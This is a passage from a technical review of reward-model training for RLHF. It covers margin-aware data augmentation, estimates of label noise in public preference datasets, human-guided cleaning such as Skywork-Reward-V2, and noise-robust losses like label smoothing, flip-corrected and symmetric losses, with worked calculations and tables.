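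$$\alpha+(1-\alpha)\,\beta\,\frac{c(\gamma_{\text{aug}})}{c(\gamma_{\text{org}})}$$

times the original curvature in every direction. With equal amounts of both kinds of data, γ_org = 2 and γ_aug = 0.5, this factor is 1.62 if β is 1. If β is below about 0.45, the theorem no longer guarantees any increase.

Paraphrases could easily have a low β because they start from existing pairs, and two responses that are similar in both wording and quality have a small feature difference ψ. The assumption about margins does not match the algorithm either, since MARS looks for its close pairs in the original dataset. Bhattacharjee and colleagues acknowledge that this is a simplification.

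A more serious limitation is that the curvature doesn't depend on the labels. Reversing a label changes ψ to −ψ and Δ to −Δ, which leaves c(Δ) and ψψ^⊤ unchanged. The theorem would therefore hold even if every augmented label were wrong, in which case high curvature would mean that training settles on bad parameters with high precision.

Curvature also can't be used to detect collapse. A reward model that gave every response the same score would have a margin of zero on every pair, so the factor c would always be at its maximum. The paper checks c and finds that it falls from the closest group of pairs to the clearest, but this follows directly from the formula. The paper also finds that curvature in the weakest direction is higher for close pairs, which is more informative because that curvature also depends on the features.

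### Accuracy rose, but did the range narrow?

Bhattacharjee and colleagues report that MARS had the highest pairwise accuracy on all three datasets, with smaller gains from uniform augmentation. On one test set, if the printed values follow the caption's order of methods, accuracy was 69.3% without augmentation, 80.7% with uniform augmentation, 79.3% with West-of-N and 81.3% with MARS. Uniform augmentation therefore accounts for 11.4 points of the 12-point gain, and choosing close pairs adds the other 0.6.

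Longer training may explain part of the larger gain. All the reward models trained for a fixed number of epochs, or passes through the data, so a model with four times as many pairs received roughly four times as many updates. A baseline trained on the 1,000 original pairs for the same number of updates would separate the effect of the paraphrases from that of the extra training.

The comparison also tests West-of-N under difficult conditions. Pace and colleagues found that the method helps most when the teacher is accurate. A small teacher trained on 1,000 pairs is unlikely to be accurate.

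The second measure is the mean margin divided by the standard deviation of the margins, which the paper calls the signal-to-noise ratio. If margins follow a normal distribution, a ratio of 0.18 corresponds to an accuracy of about 57%, and a ratio of 0.95 to about 83%.

The printed values, again read in caption order, only partly match the paper's text, which reports that uniform augmentation raised this ratio and that MARS consistently raised it most. On HH-RLHF, the ratio was 0.171 without augmentation, 0.099 with uniform augmentation, 0.162 with West-of-N and 0.181 with MARS. On PKU-SafeRLHF, MARS reached 0.304, while the other two augmentation methods, at 0.239 and 0.240, were slightly below the 0.245 for no augmentation. On UltraFeedback, all three methods raised the ratio from 0.640 to between 0.93 and 0.96, with uniform augmentation marginally ahead of MARS.

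Of these results, the drop to 0.099 on HH-RLHF looks most like damage from indiscriminate augmentation. The preferred responses stood out less clearly from the others, relative to the spread of the margins. The drop doesn't show that the range narrowed, because uniform compression shrinks the mean and the standard deviation equally and leaves their ratio unchanged.

The results therefore do not establish that any baseline had both a compressed range and lower accuracy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues interpret a higher ratio as a sign of larger margins with less variance, but the ratio could also rise when variance increases. If the mean margin rose from 0.5 to 1 and the standard deviation from 1 to 1.5, for example, the ratio would rise from 0.50 to 0.67. Reporting the mean and standard deviation separately would show how each had changed.

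The collapse that Liu and colleagues observed in robot control combined a narrow range with low accuracy. However, its labels came from a teacher's judgements, so it is not direct evidence about edited or paraphrased pairs. Random construction failures would probably have to be very common to cause a similar collapse, because a failure rate of 5% still allows margins of up to 2.94.

Edits that don't change the intended quality may also cause compression. Suppose 30% of edits have no effect on that quality, their labels are random, and the reward model can't distinguish them from successful edits. Half of these random labels, or 15% of all labels, contradict the pattern in the successful edits, which limits the margin to log(0.85/0.15) = 1.73. Asking for larger edits would make these failures less common but could change other qualities too.

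### Small differences in policy wins

Bhattacharjee and colleagues used each reward model to train policies from two small language models, then had a third model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, judge their answers. The table gives the percentage of comparisons won by the policy trained with MARS.

| Policy | Dataset | MARS against West-of-N | MARS against uniform augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama-1.1B | HH-RLHF | 52 | 51 |
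| TinyLlama-1.1B | PKU-SafeRLHF | 54 | 58 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | UltraFeedback | 55 | 51 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | HH-RLHF | 62 | 52 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | PKU-SafeRLHF | 52 | 53 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | UltraFeedback | 54 | 52 |

All 12 results favour MARS, which would be unlikely if the judge chose at random. But the results are not independent, because they involve only six MARS policies, trained with three MARS reward models. One reward model that turned out well by chance would improve four results at once.

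Most of the individual differences are small. Distinguishing a win rate of 52% from 50% by two standard errors takes about 2,500 comparisons. The average win rate is 54.8% against West-of-N and 52.8% against uniform augmentation. The advantage over uniform augmentation should be small if the two methods distribute their paraphrases almost equally. The table does not include a policy whose reward model was trained on the original pairs alone, so it cannot show how much augmentation itself helped.

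A later version of *MARS* (2026), with the new subtitle *Margin and Semantic-Aware Data Augmentation for Reward Modeling*, still prioritizes close pairs but adds a second stage that uses semantic distance to increase the contrast between the preferred response and the other. It also adds tests on RewardBench and on AlpacaEval, a benchmark that compares models' answers to instructions, and reports improvements over existing methods on both. It concludes that augmentation works best when guided by both margins and semantic distance, which in effect revises the original claim that margins are the key to choosing pairs.

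Greater semantic distance also gives the model more irrelevant differences to learn from. Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, therefore argue that the best pairs combine a large difference in reward with a small distance between the responses. Selecting pairs by this rule improved results on three benchmarks, though their experiments trained a policy directly on preferences. For reward models, *When Distance Distracts* found that very similar responses produce weak updates. A pair may therefore need enough distance for the model to learn from it, but not so much that the model can predict the label from length or topic.

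### Should training favour easy or hard pairs?

Confidence filters keep pairs that the teacher ranks clearly. Crome keeps edited pairs unless the baseline predicts the intended label with high confidence, and MARS makes more copies of pairs with small margins. The table shows how each rule treats three pairs whose intended labels are known.

| Baseline's probability for the response intended as better | Margin | Confidence filter at 0.8 | Crome | MARS |
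|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 2.94 | Keeps the pair | Drops the pair | Fewer paraphrases |
| 0.60 | 0.41 | Drops the pair | Keeps the pair | More paraphrases |
| 0.05 | −2.94 | Reverses the label and keeps the pair | Keeps the pair | Fewer paraphrases |

Where the baseline agrees with the intended label, a confidence filter at 0.8 and Crome's filter give opposite results on almost every pair. Both results can be sensible because the labels come from different sources.

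With pseudo-labels, the model's confidence is the only evidence for the label, so it makes sense to drop the uncertain pairs.

The evidence for a constructed label is the edit that created the pair. If an LLM inserts a false date into a correct answer, the original is better even if the reward model scores the two equally. Such a pair is useful because the reward model has not yet learned to tell the two answers apart. *APLOT* also reports that ordinary Bradley-Terry models separate hard pairs poorly, but it addresses this by changing the loss rather than the data.

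Even for constructed labels, disagreement with the baseline is partly evidence that the edit failed. Suppose that a share φ of edits fail, that the baseline ranks pairs correctly with probability a, and that the two kinds of error are independent. Among the pairs on which the baseline prefers the other response, the share with a wrong label is

$$\frac{\varphi a}{\varphi a+(1-\varphi)(1-a)}$$

| Accuracy of the baseline | Wrong labels if 5% of edits fail | Wrong labels if 10% of edits fail |
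|---|---|---|
| 70% | 11% | 21% |
| 80% | 17% | 31% |
| 90% | 32% | 50% |
| 95% | 50% | 68% |

Selecting disagreements works well when the baseline is weak and the edits are reliable. Once the baseline makes fewer mistakes than the editor, most disagreements are failed edits. A developer who repeats the process with better and better reward models would have to improve the editing at the same rate.

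An independent check can prevent much of this. With an 80% accurate baseline and a 5% failure rate, a verifier that is right 90% of the time would reduce the share of wrong labels from 17% of all disagreements to about 2% of those it accepts. The verifier has to make different mistakes from the editor. If the same LLM writes the false date and then checks the answer, it may miss the same failures both times.

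MARS takes its labels from the dataset rather than from a teacher or an edit with an intended effect. They are therefore only as reliable as the original annotations on close pairs, and the model's uncertainty doesn't make them more reliable. Wu's experiments with reversed labels suggest that close pairs matter a great deal to a reward model and that wrong labels on them can do great harm. Where annotations are doubtful, asking another person to judge a close pair would add evidence that a paraphrase cannot.

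## Audits and cleaning of real preference datasets

Researchers know the flip rate when they flip labels on purpose, but they don't know the error rate of a real dataset because there is no error-free set of labels to compare it with. Estimates for public datasets range from about 1% to nearly 50%, depending heavily on what counts as an error. Cleaning has raised ranking accuracy most when careful human judgements guided it. Automatic filters have done less for accuracy, although one widened reward models' margins.

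### What agreement between AI and human labels measures

*High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, an October 2026 study, replaced human labels with those of an LLM judge, Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Its 155,577 pairs came from Arena, a website where people vote on answers from different chatbots. The judge chose the same response as the voter on 68.1% of pairs.

The paper calls this figure accuracy, but it only measures agreement, because the votes contain errors too. Suppose a label is correct if it matches what most people would choose, and the voters and the judge make mistakes independently. If voters are right with probability a and the judge with probability b, they agree with probability ab + (1−a)(1−b). The table shows how accurate the judge must be to produce 68.1% agreement.

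| Correct human labels | Implied accuracy of the judge |
|---|---|
| 100% | 68.1% |
| 90% | 72.6% |
| 80% | 80.2% |
| 70% | 95.3% |

The same agreement rate could therefore come from a mediocre judge or a nearly perfect one. If voters and judge share a bias, such as a preference for long answers, they make some of the same mistakes. These count as agreement, so the judge is less accurate than the table implies.

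Agreement also depends on who supplied the human labels. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested LLM judges on PPE Preference, a benchmark of real human preferences, and on its own test set. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) cites two rates of agreement between people.

| Labels compared | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash and Arena voters | 68.1% |
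| GPT-4o and PPE Preference | 67.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and PPE Preference | 67.3% |
| GPT-4o and the Skywork test set | 74.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the Skywork test set | 72.1% |
| OpenAI's labellers with each other | 72.6% |
| Anthropic's researchers and crowd workers | about 63% |

GPT-4o's agreement rate differs by 6.6 percentage points between two sets of human labels, so a single rate is weak evidence of the judge's skill. Noise in the votes doesn't fully explain the low rates, because the PPE Preference labels are predictable enough for the best Skywork reward model to agree with 79.8% of them. The model's advantage over the LLM judges may come partly from better judgement and partly from learning voters' habits.

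### Noise estimates for public datasets

Pan and colleagues estimated the noise in five public datasets with Cleanlab, software that flags labels contradicting a trained classifier's predictions.

| Dataset | Source of labels | Samples | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and LLMs | 118,251 | 1.44% |
| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 3.58% |
| UltraFeedback | LLM | 97,816 | 6.09% |
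| HH-RLHF | People | 321,600 | 38.97% |
| SHP | People | 355,456 | 47.77% |

The figure for HH-RLHF probably overstates the share of wrong preferences. It covers 321,600 samples, exactly twice the dataset's 160,800 training pairs, so the audit seems to have counted each response separately. Pan and colleagues study reward models that learn a target value for one response at a time, but an HH-RLHF label only records which of two responses was preferred. A poor answer is labeled as preferred if the other was worse, and a classifier that scores it alone may reasonably give it a different label.

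Held-out results support this reading. If people had mislabelled 39% of pairs at random, even a perfect ranking would match only 61% of the labels, but the noise-resistant method that Cho and colleagues tested on HH-RLHF matched 66.8%. A 39% error rate could be consistent with this result only if the errors followed a learnable pattern.

A low error estimate from Cleanlab doesn't prove that the labels are clean, because Cleanlab cannot flag a mistake that its classifier also makes. An LLM judge with a consistent bias produces errors that the classifier can learn, so the audit may miss many of them in a dataset like UltraFeedback. Inconsistent human mistakes are easier to detect.

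The share of flagged labels also doesn't predict how useful a dataset is. Liu and colleagues trained a separate reward model on each of about 40 public datasets and averaged its scores on seven benchmarks. The model trained on a version of UltraFeedback averaged 68.8 and the one trained on a version of HelpSteer averaged 61.7, although HelpSteer had fewer flagged labels. A dataset's size and range of topics matter too. A model trained on all the datasets together averaged 68.9, slightly below the 69.4 from the best single dataset.

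### Preference strength

Wang and colleagues looked for wrong labels by training ten reward models on the same HH-RLHF data in different random orders. The preference strength of a pair is the average margin across the ten models:

$$s = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{m=1}^{10}\big(r_m(x,y_+) - r_m(x,y_-)\big)$$

A negative preference strength means that the reward models, on average, give a higher score to the response that was labeled as worse, even though they trained on that label. About 25% of the training pairs had negative values. In one pair, with a strength of −5.86, a user asks how to study efficiently. The response labeled as better remarks that this is a tough question, and the one labeled as worse is a paragraph of study advice.

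To test the measure, Wang and colleagues sorted validation pairs by strength, divided them into groups of 500 and labeled them with GPT-4. They also divided the training set into tenths by strength and trained a new reward model on each tenth.

| Preference strength | GPT-4's agreement with the original labels | Validation accuracy after training on similar pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 16.4% | Below 50% (lowest two tenths) |
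| Near zero | 54.4% | About 50% (next two tenths) |
| Highest | 95.6% | Well above 50% |

Reversing the labels of the lowest 20% of pairs and retraining substantially improved validation accuracy. These pairs therefore contained useful information, but their original labels favored the wrong response.

The strongest tenth of pairs did not produce the best reward model. The model's training loss quickly fell to almost zero while its validation loss rose, and Wang and colleagues think it learned superficial patterns. Soft labels, which set the target probability for the preferred response slightly below 1, slowed this overfitting and improved accuracy. Requiring larger margins on stronger pairs helped only a little alone on this tenth, but worked well with soft labels.

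In full training runs, Wang and colleagues compared their methods on the original validation labels, on GPT-4's labels, and on the pairs where the two agreed. With ordinary training, accuracy on the original labels reached the highest level of any method but declined after about 4,500 steps, and accuracy on the other two sets fluctuated. Methods that reversed or softened doubtful labels were more stable and did better overall. A developer who used only the original validation set might have rejected these methods, because a model gains accuracy on that set by reproducing the dataset's errors.

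These experiments show that the weakest pairs contradict the rest of the data, but not that their labels are mistaken. Suppose 75% of raters prefer detailed answers and 25% prefer short ones. Ten models trained on the raters' labels would all learn to favour detail, and the pairs won by short answers would get negative strengths. A model trained only on those pairs would rank most validation pairs the wrong way, and reversing their labels would fix this, even though no rater had made a mistake.

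Reversing the minority labels also removes the contradictions that limited the margins. Like majority voting, this restores the lost range if those labels were mistakes, but makes the reward model overconfident if they were real preferences.

### Filtering by preference difference

In *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) used a simpler filter. They trained one reward model on HH-RLHF, computed the absolute value of its margin on each pair, and trained a new model on the pairs with the largest values. This removes close pairs but keeps pairs where the first model strongly disagrees with the label, because the absolute value discards the margin's sign. A pair with a margin of −5.86 would pass easily, although it would count as a likely error under Wang and colleagues' measure.

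The size of the difference did predict how consistently an LLM would judge a pair. Lin and colleagues asked GPT-4 to judge 512 pairs 12 times each. It gave the same answer all 12 times on more than half of the pairs in the fifth with the largest differences, compared with fewer than 40% in the fifth with the smallest. It agreed with 83% of the original labels in the first group and fewer than half in the second.

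When Lin and colleagues filtered the data and kept between 40% and 90% of it, the new reward models ranked test pairs about as accurately as models trained on random subsets of the same size. But what the paper calls "calibrated accuracy", the average probability that the model gives to the preferred response, rose as the filter became stricter, while it fell as the random subsets shrank. Wider margins can raise this average without any change in ranking. If a model ranks 70% of pairs correctly and every margin has a size of 1, the average is 0.59. Doubling every margin raises it to 0.65.

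The result is evidence that filtering widened the margins without changing ranking accuracy. This fits the earlier derivation, since close pairs have the most contradictory labels. It doesn't show that the predicted probabilities became more reliable, which would require comparing them with how often people chose each response.

The policies trained on these reward models improved as well. GPT-4 compared their answers to 512 test prompts with the dataset's preferred responses.

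| Policy | All data | Best random subset | Best filtered subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 64.8% | 61.5% | 69.9% |
| Llama-2-7B | 80.1% | 80.5% | 89.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 64.3% | 68.8% | 75.0% |

Choosing the best subset size after seeing the results inflates the figures in both of the last two columns, but the filtered subsets were still ahead by 6 to 9 points. Keeping less than half of the data usually reduced the benefit. Lin and colleagues attribute this decline to the reward model learning an oversimplified preference.

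Lin and colleagues' theoretical argument is weaker than these results. For each pair, they compare the loss under its single label with the loss averaged over many raters. The two losses differ by (1−p)Δ, where p is the probability that a rater prefers the labelled response and Δ is the margin. They average the squares of 1−p and Δ separately and conclude that pairs with a high p have the smallest error. However, their model calculates p from Δ, so the two factors are not independent. With p = σ(Δ), the squared difference is zero at a margin of 0, peaks at a margin of about 1.3 and then declines. The argument therefore supports keeping very clear pairs but not removing the closest ones.

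### Skywork-Reward-V2: human checks at scale

The largest cleaning project of this kind produced Skywork-Reward-V2, a family of reward models with up to 8 billion parameters. Liu and colleagues started with 40 million preference pairs from public datasets and kept 26 million after a two-stage cleaning process.

In the first stage, they built a reliable core of about 1 million pairs over eight rounds:

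1. Human annotators verify a set of pairs, starting from an earlier Skywork dataset. They may search the web, run code and consult LLMs, but must make the final decision themselves.
2. A Bradley-Terry reward model trains on pairs labelled by LLMs, and the human-verified pairs serve as its test.
3. For each human-verified pair that the reward model gets wrong, the system finds up to eight similar pairs in the unverified data. It finds fewer when the model is right but unsure.
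4. Several LLMs label the new pairs, with similar human-labelled pairs in the prompt as examples. The system combines their answers, and the next round begins.

The second stage needed no further human work. Liu and colleagues trained a "gold" reward model on the human-verified pairs alone. They kept a pair from the remaining data if its original label agreed with the gold model and with either the LLM judges or the best reward model from the first stage. Agreement only required a probability above 0.5, so this filter kept close pairs that a confidence filter in self-training would discard. In an experimental version, they also added the 14 million discarded pairs to the training data with their labels reversed.

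Liu and colleagues checked the filter by having people judge random samples of kept and reversed pairs. They also compared their own reward models with two earlier ones.

| Reward model used as filter | People agreed with the kept label | People agreed with the reversed label |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier Skywork model, 8B | 69% | 57% |
| Earlier Skywork model, 27B | 72% | 61% |
| Both earlier models | 71% | 60% |
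| Best first-stage model | 78% | 79% |
| Gold model | 84% | 88% |
| Best first-stage model and gold model | 86% | 92% |

Reversing labels is risky with a weak filter. With the earlier 8B model, 43 of every 100 reversals would have turned a label that people agreed with into one they disagreed with, compared with 8 of every 100 with the final combination.

The check also implies a rough error rate for the original data. If the samples represent all 26 million kept and 14 million discarded pairs, people would disagree with 14% of the original labels in the kept group and 92% in the discarded group, or about 41% overall. Reversing the discarded labels would lower this to 12%. However, the paper gives no sample size for the check, and people following a different protocol might have chosen differently.

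### Was it the quality or the amount of data?

Liu and colleagues tested this on an early version of the dataset, which had 16 million pairs. They trained reward models on the data accumulated after each round and averaged their benchmark scores. "Corrected" data include the rejected pairs with their labels reversed.

| Data collected up to | Original labels | Filtered with human guidance | Filtered and corrected with human guidance | Filtered by LLMs and a reward model | Filtered and corrected by LLMs and a reward model |
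|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 70.0 | 71.0 | 73.0 | 71.0 | 70.5 |
| Round 1 | 70.5 | 74.0 | 77.0 | 71.5 | 71.0 |
| Round 4 | 71.0 | 75.0 | 79.0 | 72.2 | 72.0 |
| Round 8 | 72.2 | 79.0 | 83.0 | 74.2 | 74.5 |

Filtering with human guidance removed some pairs from the original data but raised the score by 6.8 points in round 8. Adding those pairs back with reversed labels raised it by another 4 points. The original and corrected data contain mostly the same responses, so most of the 10.8-point difference must come from the labels. Without human guidance, reversing labels made almost no difference.

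Adding 12 million uncleaned pairs in the second stage did not improve on the starting model, while a model trained on about 290,000 cleaned pairs outscored the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. Random errors alone are unlikely to explain this, because by the earlier formula, 12 million pairs with 41% random flips should be worth about 360,000 clean ones. If the 41% estimate is roughly right for these pairs, many of the errors must follow a pattern, or the pairs must have other faults, such as too little variety.

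The quality of the human annotation also mattered. In a test on a single round, annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised the score by 0.4 points. Giving them extra information about each task, including what a good answer should contain, increased the gain to 1.1 points, and the full protocol with search and other tools increased it to 3.2. Liu and colleagues used different pairs for each condition, and the choice of pairs alone could change the score by up to 0.6 points, so the smallest gain may be due to chance. In another test, filtering by LLMs alone added 0.1 points.

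None of these scores measures the output range directly, but the Ties category of RewardBench v2 comes closest. It tests whether a reward model gives equally good answers similar scores while separating them from wrong ones. The earlier 8B Skywork model scored 74.1 and the new one 81.2, or 83.9 with the reversed pairs included. Cleaning therefore doesn't seem to have made the new model separate equally good answers arbitrarily, though other differences between the models may also have affected the result.

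### Weighting pairs instead of removing them

*High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* gives every training pair a weight instead of keeping or dropping it. The reward model minimises

$$L^w(\theta) = \sum_i w_i\,\ell_i(\theta)$$

where ℓᵢ is the usual loss on pair i and wᵢ is its weight. All weights start at 1. The method trains the model and measures its loss on a small trusted dataset. It then works backwards through the training steps to calculate how a small change in each weight would have changed that loss. Pairs that made the trusted loss worse lose weight, down to a minimum of zero, and the process repeats.

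Reducing the weight of flipped pairs can restore margins even without removing those pairs entirely. With a random flip rate of 30%, the ceiling on the margin is 0.85. If the method halved the weight of every flipped pair and left the others at 1, the effective flip rate would fall to 17.6% and the ceiling would rise to 1.54.

In the main test, a reward model trained on the 155,577 Arena votes had a loss of 0.663 on science, mathematics and coding pairs, only slightly better than the 0.693 of a model that gives every response the same score. Weighting reduced the loss to 0.557. The paper reports loss rather than pairwise accuracy, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from better rankings and how much from better-sized margins.

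This test also does not isolate wrong labels. An Arena vote on a poem may be correct but irrelevant to coding, and the method lowers its weight even if it is correct. An experiment with 10,000 examples that Arena had flagged as bot activity or manipulation is closer to a test of noise. Adding them to human votes could raise the loss, especially when there were few human votes, and weighting reversed the increase in almost every case. The weights of the flagged examples fell during training.

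The most relevant test for synthetic preferences combined 45,000 human labels with 110,000 from Gemini. The mixture did worse than the human labels alone when all labels had equal weight, but better than either source when the weights were learned. Gemini's labels were therefore useful, and the problem was that training treated all of them as equally reliable.

A second measure was how well the reward model ranked the chatbots in Arena by the average score of their answers. Over nine tests with different held-out chatbots, the median rank correlation with the human ranking rose from 0.83 to 0.88 when the weights were chosen to lower the loss, and to 0.95 when they were chosen to improve the ranking. The improvement is in comparing chatbots on average, which is easier than comparing two answers to one prompt.

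Learning the weights takes several training runs, but a developer can do this with a small model, since weights from a model with 0.5 billion parameters also helped models with up to 7 billion. The main requirement is a trusted dataset that represents the intended use. In some runs the weights overfitted to this dataset, so the loss on the trusted pairs kept falling after the test loss had stopped improving.

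### When filtering adds little or shares the error

Reward models can improve without cleaner labels. In *Beyond Length Scaling*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained generative reward models on 9,000 examples with written rationales. Reorganising the rationales to suit each kind of task raised average accuracy on five benchmarks from 73.3% to 75.1%. They also merged the evaluation principles, such as accuracy or clarity, from four rationales per pair. Keeping only the ten most frequent principles worked best, and keeping all of them worked better than keeping a random selection.

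Filtering can also do harm, because a filter built from reward models can share their biases. A reward model that favours long answers will tend to keep wrong labels that favour long answers and discard correct ones that favour short answers. The new reward model then learns the bias from data that look unusually consistent. Using several models helps only if they make different mistakes. Wang and colleagues' ten models shared the same training data, so a bias in those data could affect all ten votes. In the Skywork check, two earlier reward models together filtered no better than the stronger one alone, but combining the gold model with the best first-stage model improved on both.

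Other selection rules can introduce their own bias. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* compared its weights with TracIn, a method that scores each training pair by its estimated effect on the trusted loss and keeps the highest-scoring pairs. The preferred response was the shorter one in 40% of pairs in the full Arena data, but in 81% of the pairs in the 10% that TracIn kept. The reward model trained on those pairs had a test loss of 1.74, far worse than the 0.693 of a model that scores every response the same. A loss that high requires confident mistakes, so filtering had led the model to score some rejected responses well above the preferred ones.

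## Changes to the training method tested against noise

A developer can also leave the noisy labels in place and change the loss or the training algorithm. Several such changes raised accuracy in tests where labels were flipped at random, but much of the gain often appeared even when no labels were flipped. Label smoothing narrows the reward model's output range, while most of the alternatives should widen it, some without limit.

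In the formulas below, m is the margin in favour of the labelled response and ℓ(m) = −log σ(m) is the ordinary loss. Reversing the label changes the loss to ℓ(−m), and the difference is exactly the margin:

$$\ell(-m)=\ell(m)+m$$

### Label smoothing and its cap

Ordinary training treats each label as certain, so the target probability for the preferred response is 1. Label smoothing lowers this target to 1−α, which gives the loss

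$$\ell_\alpha(m)=(1-\alpha)\,\ell(m)+\alpha\,\ell(-m)$$

This loss is lowest when σ(m) = 1−α, so the best margin is

$$m=\log\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}$$

With α = 0.1, smoothing caps the margin at 2.20 even if the label is clean and every rater agrees with it. Random flips cap the margin by the same formula, because smoothing a clean label by α has the same average effect as flipping a share α of its copies.

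Setting α to the true flip rate therefore compresses the margins a second time instead of cancelling the flips. At a flip rate of 0.2, the flips shrink a true margin of 3 to 1.22, and smoothing with α = 0.2 shrinks it further to 0.68.

Smoothing helps when a network memorises individual labels. If the network has memorised a flipped label, the ordinary loss keeps pushing the margin in the wrong direction, while the smoothed loss stops once the margin reaches a cap. The cap also limits a student's confidence in its teacher's systematic errors, although the student still ranks those pairs wrongly. The developer has to choose α but doesn't need to know the exact flip rate.

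*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* includes label smoothing as a baseline for separate reward models. With Gemma-2B, 40,000 training pairs and 25% of the labels flipped, smoothing raised RewardBench accuracy from 61.1% to 65.8%. Accuracy on held-out pairs from the training source barely changed, at 65.7% compared with 66.0%. Without added flips, the smoothed model scored only 61.1% on RewardBench. Flipping a quarter of the labels is unlikely to have improved the smoothed model, so differences of a few points in this experiment may be due to chance.

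### A loss that corrects for flips

If the flip rate is known, a different loss can remove the compression. Chowdhury and colleagues use this one in robust DPO:

$$\hat\ell(m)=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m)-\varepsilon\,\ell(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

Suppose a pair has a margin of m in favour of its correct label. A share 1−ε of its labels are correct and each contributes the corrected loss at m. The other labels are flipped and each contributes the corrected loss at −m. In the average, the terms with ℓ(−m) cancel, which leaves

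$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)^2-\varepsilon^2}{1-2\varepsilon}\,\ell(m)=\ell(m)$$

The corrected loss is therefore unbiased, meaning that its average over random flips equals the ordinary loss on clean labels. With plenty of data, the model learns a margin of 3 when the true margin is 3.

This correction works only if the developer enters the right flip rate. If the true rate is 0.2 and the developer enters 0.1, a true margin of 3 becomes 1.65. If the true rate is 0.1 and the developer enters 0.2, the correction for the same margin implies that about 110% of raters prefer the better response. No finite margin can fit that percentage, so the margin keeps growing.

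The correction removes the bias but also increases the variance of the push. At a margin of 3 and a flip rate of 0.2, it raises the upward push of a correct label from 0.05 to 0.38 and the downward push of a flipped one from 0.95 to 1.29. For a given mix of labels, the variance rises by a factor of 1/(1−2ε)², the same factor by which flips increase the number of labels needed, so the correction cannot restore the information lost to flips.

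The identity at the start of this section gives a simpler form of the corrected loss:

$$\hat\ell(m)=\ell(m)-\frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}\,m$$

The ordinary loss never falls below zero, but the extra term has no lower limit. At a flip rate of 0.2, a margin of 30 gives a loss of about −10. A flexible network can therefore lower its training loss indefinitely by widening the margin on a single pair, even a mislabeled one.

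Collecting a few labels per pair does not solve this. Suppose five raters label a pair with a true margin of 3 and a flip rate of 0.2. The ordinary loss has no finite best margin if all five labels agree, which happens 27% of the time. The corrected loss has none if at least four agree, which happens 69% of the time. The developer still needs early stopping or a penalty on large scores.

*Two Minds Better Than One* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2025) tested both losses on separate reward models built on Llama-3.2-3B and trained on HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback and Skywork-Reward, an earlier dataset from the Skywork project. The table averages accuracy on RewardBench for all three datasets and on held-out pairs for the first two.

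| Labels flipped | Ordinary loss (%) | Label smoothing (%) | Flip-corrected loss (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 72.6 | 72.6 | 74.1 |
| 20% | 67.8 | 69.9 | 70.0 |
| 40% | 62.8 | 61.9 | 62.3 |

Both alternatives gained about 2 points at a flip rate of 20% and fell slightly behind the ordinary loss at 40%. The decline is plausible for the corrected loss because its variance grows quickly. Its lead without flips is harder to interpret because the corrected and ordinary losses are identical at ε = 0. The dataset's original errors could explain the lead if the researchers set ε above zero.

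The paper's two formulas are also wrong as printed, because the second term of each uses the same margin as the first instead of the reversed one. Each formula therefore simplifies to the ordinary loss. This is probably a misprint, but if the code contained the same mistake, the differences in the table would be due only to chance.

### Symmetric losses

Nishimori and colleagues avoid the need for a flip rate by using a symmetric loss, one that satisfies

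$$\ell_{\text{sym}}(m)+\ell_{\text{sym}}(-m)=K$$

for some constant K. An example is the sigmoid loss, 1/(1+eᵐ), for which K is 1. Under random flips, its average becomes

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell_{\text{sym}}(m)+\varepsilon\,\ell_{\text{sym}}(-m)=(1-2\varepsilon)\,\ell_{\text{sym}}(m)+\varepsilon K$$

Flipping labels scales the loss down and adds a constant, but neither change affects which reward model has the lowest loss. This holds for any flip rate below one half, so the developer doesn't need to know the rate.

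The sigmoid loss also produces a much smaller gradient than the ordinary loss when a label contradicts the model. If the model scores the other response higher by 3, the gradient with respect to that margin has a magnitude of 0.045, compared with 0.95 under the ordinary loss. This limits the damage from a wrong label, but it also slows the correction of a confident mistake when the label is right.

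Symmetric losses preserve rankings but not the size of the margins. If 60% of raters prefer A to B, the ordinary loss is lowest at a margin of 0.41. The sigmoid loss averages 0.6 − 0.2σ(m), which keeps falling as the margin grows, so no finite margin is optimal, whether the majority is slight or unanimous. The final margins depend on when training stops, so the output range is a poor measure of how strongly people prefer one response to another.

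This insensitivity to margin size helps when flips affect some pairs more than others. In the earlier example, where flips affected only one of three comparisons, the ordinary loss ranked two responses in the wrong order. The sigmoid loss only requires each margin to have the right sign, so its ideal solution keeps the correct order. Nishimori and colleagues do not claim this protection. Their guarantee assumes unlimited data and errors that don't depend on the content of the responses.

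They tested separate reward models on images rather than text. Each of the 10,000 training pairs contained two handwritten digits, and larger digits had higher true rewards. The table shows the average accuracy over five training runs. The ramp and unhinged losses are also symmetric.

| Flip rate | Ordinary loss (%) | Sigmoid (%) | Ramp (%) | Unhinged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 89.8 | 91.2 | 92.2 | 77.7 |
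| 10% | 80.8 | 88.9 | 89.9 | 76.9 |
| 20% | 73.9 | 85.6 | 86.8 | 74.0 |
| 30% | 66.2 | 80.9 | 82.2 | 70.0 |
| 40% | 58.3 | 68.8 | 70.8 | 61.6 |

The ordinary loss deteriorated much faster here than in the experiments with language reward models described earlier. These networks trained for 100 passes through a small dataset, so they had ample opportunity to memorise flipped labels. Much of the advantage of the sigmoid and ramp losses may come from resisting memorisation, so the benefit could be smaller for a reward model trained for only one or two passes.

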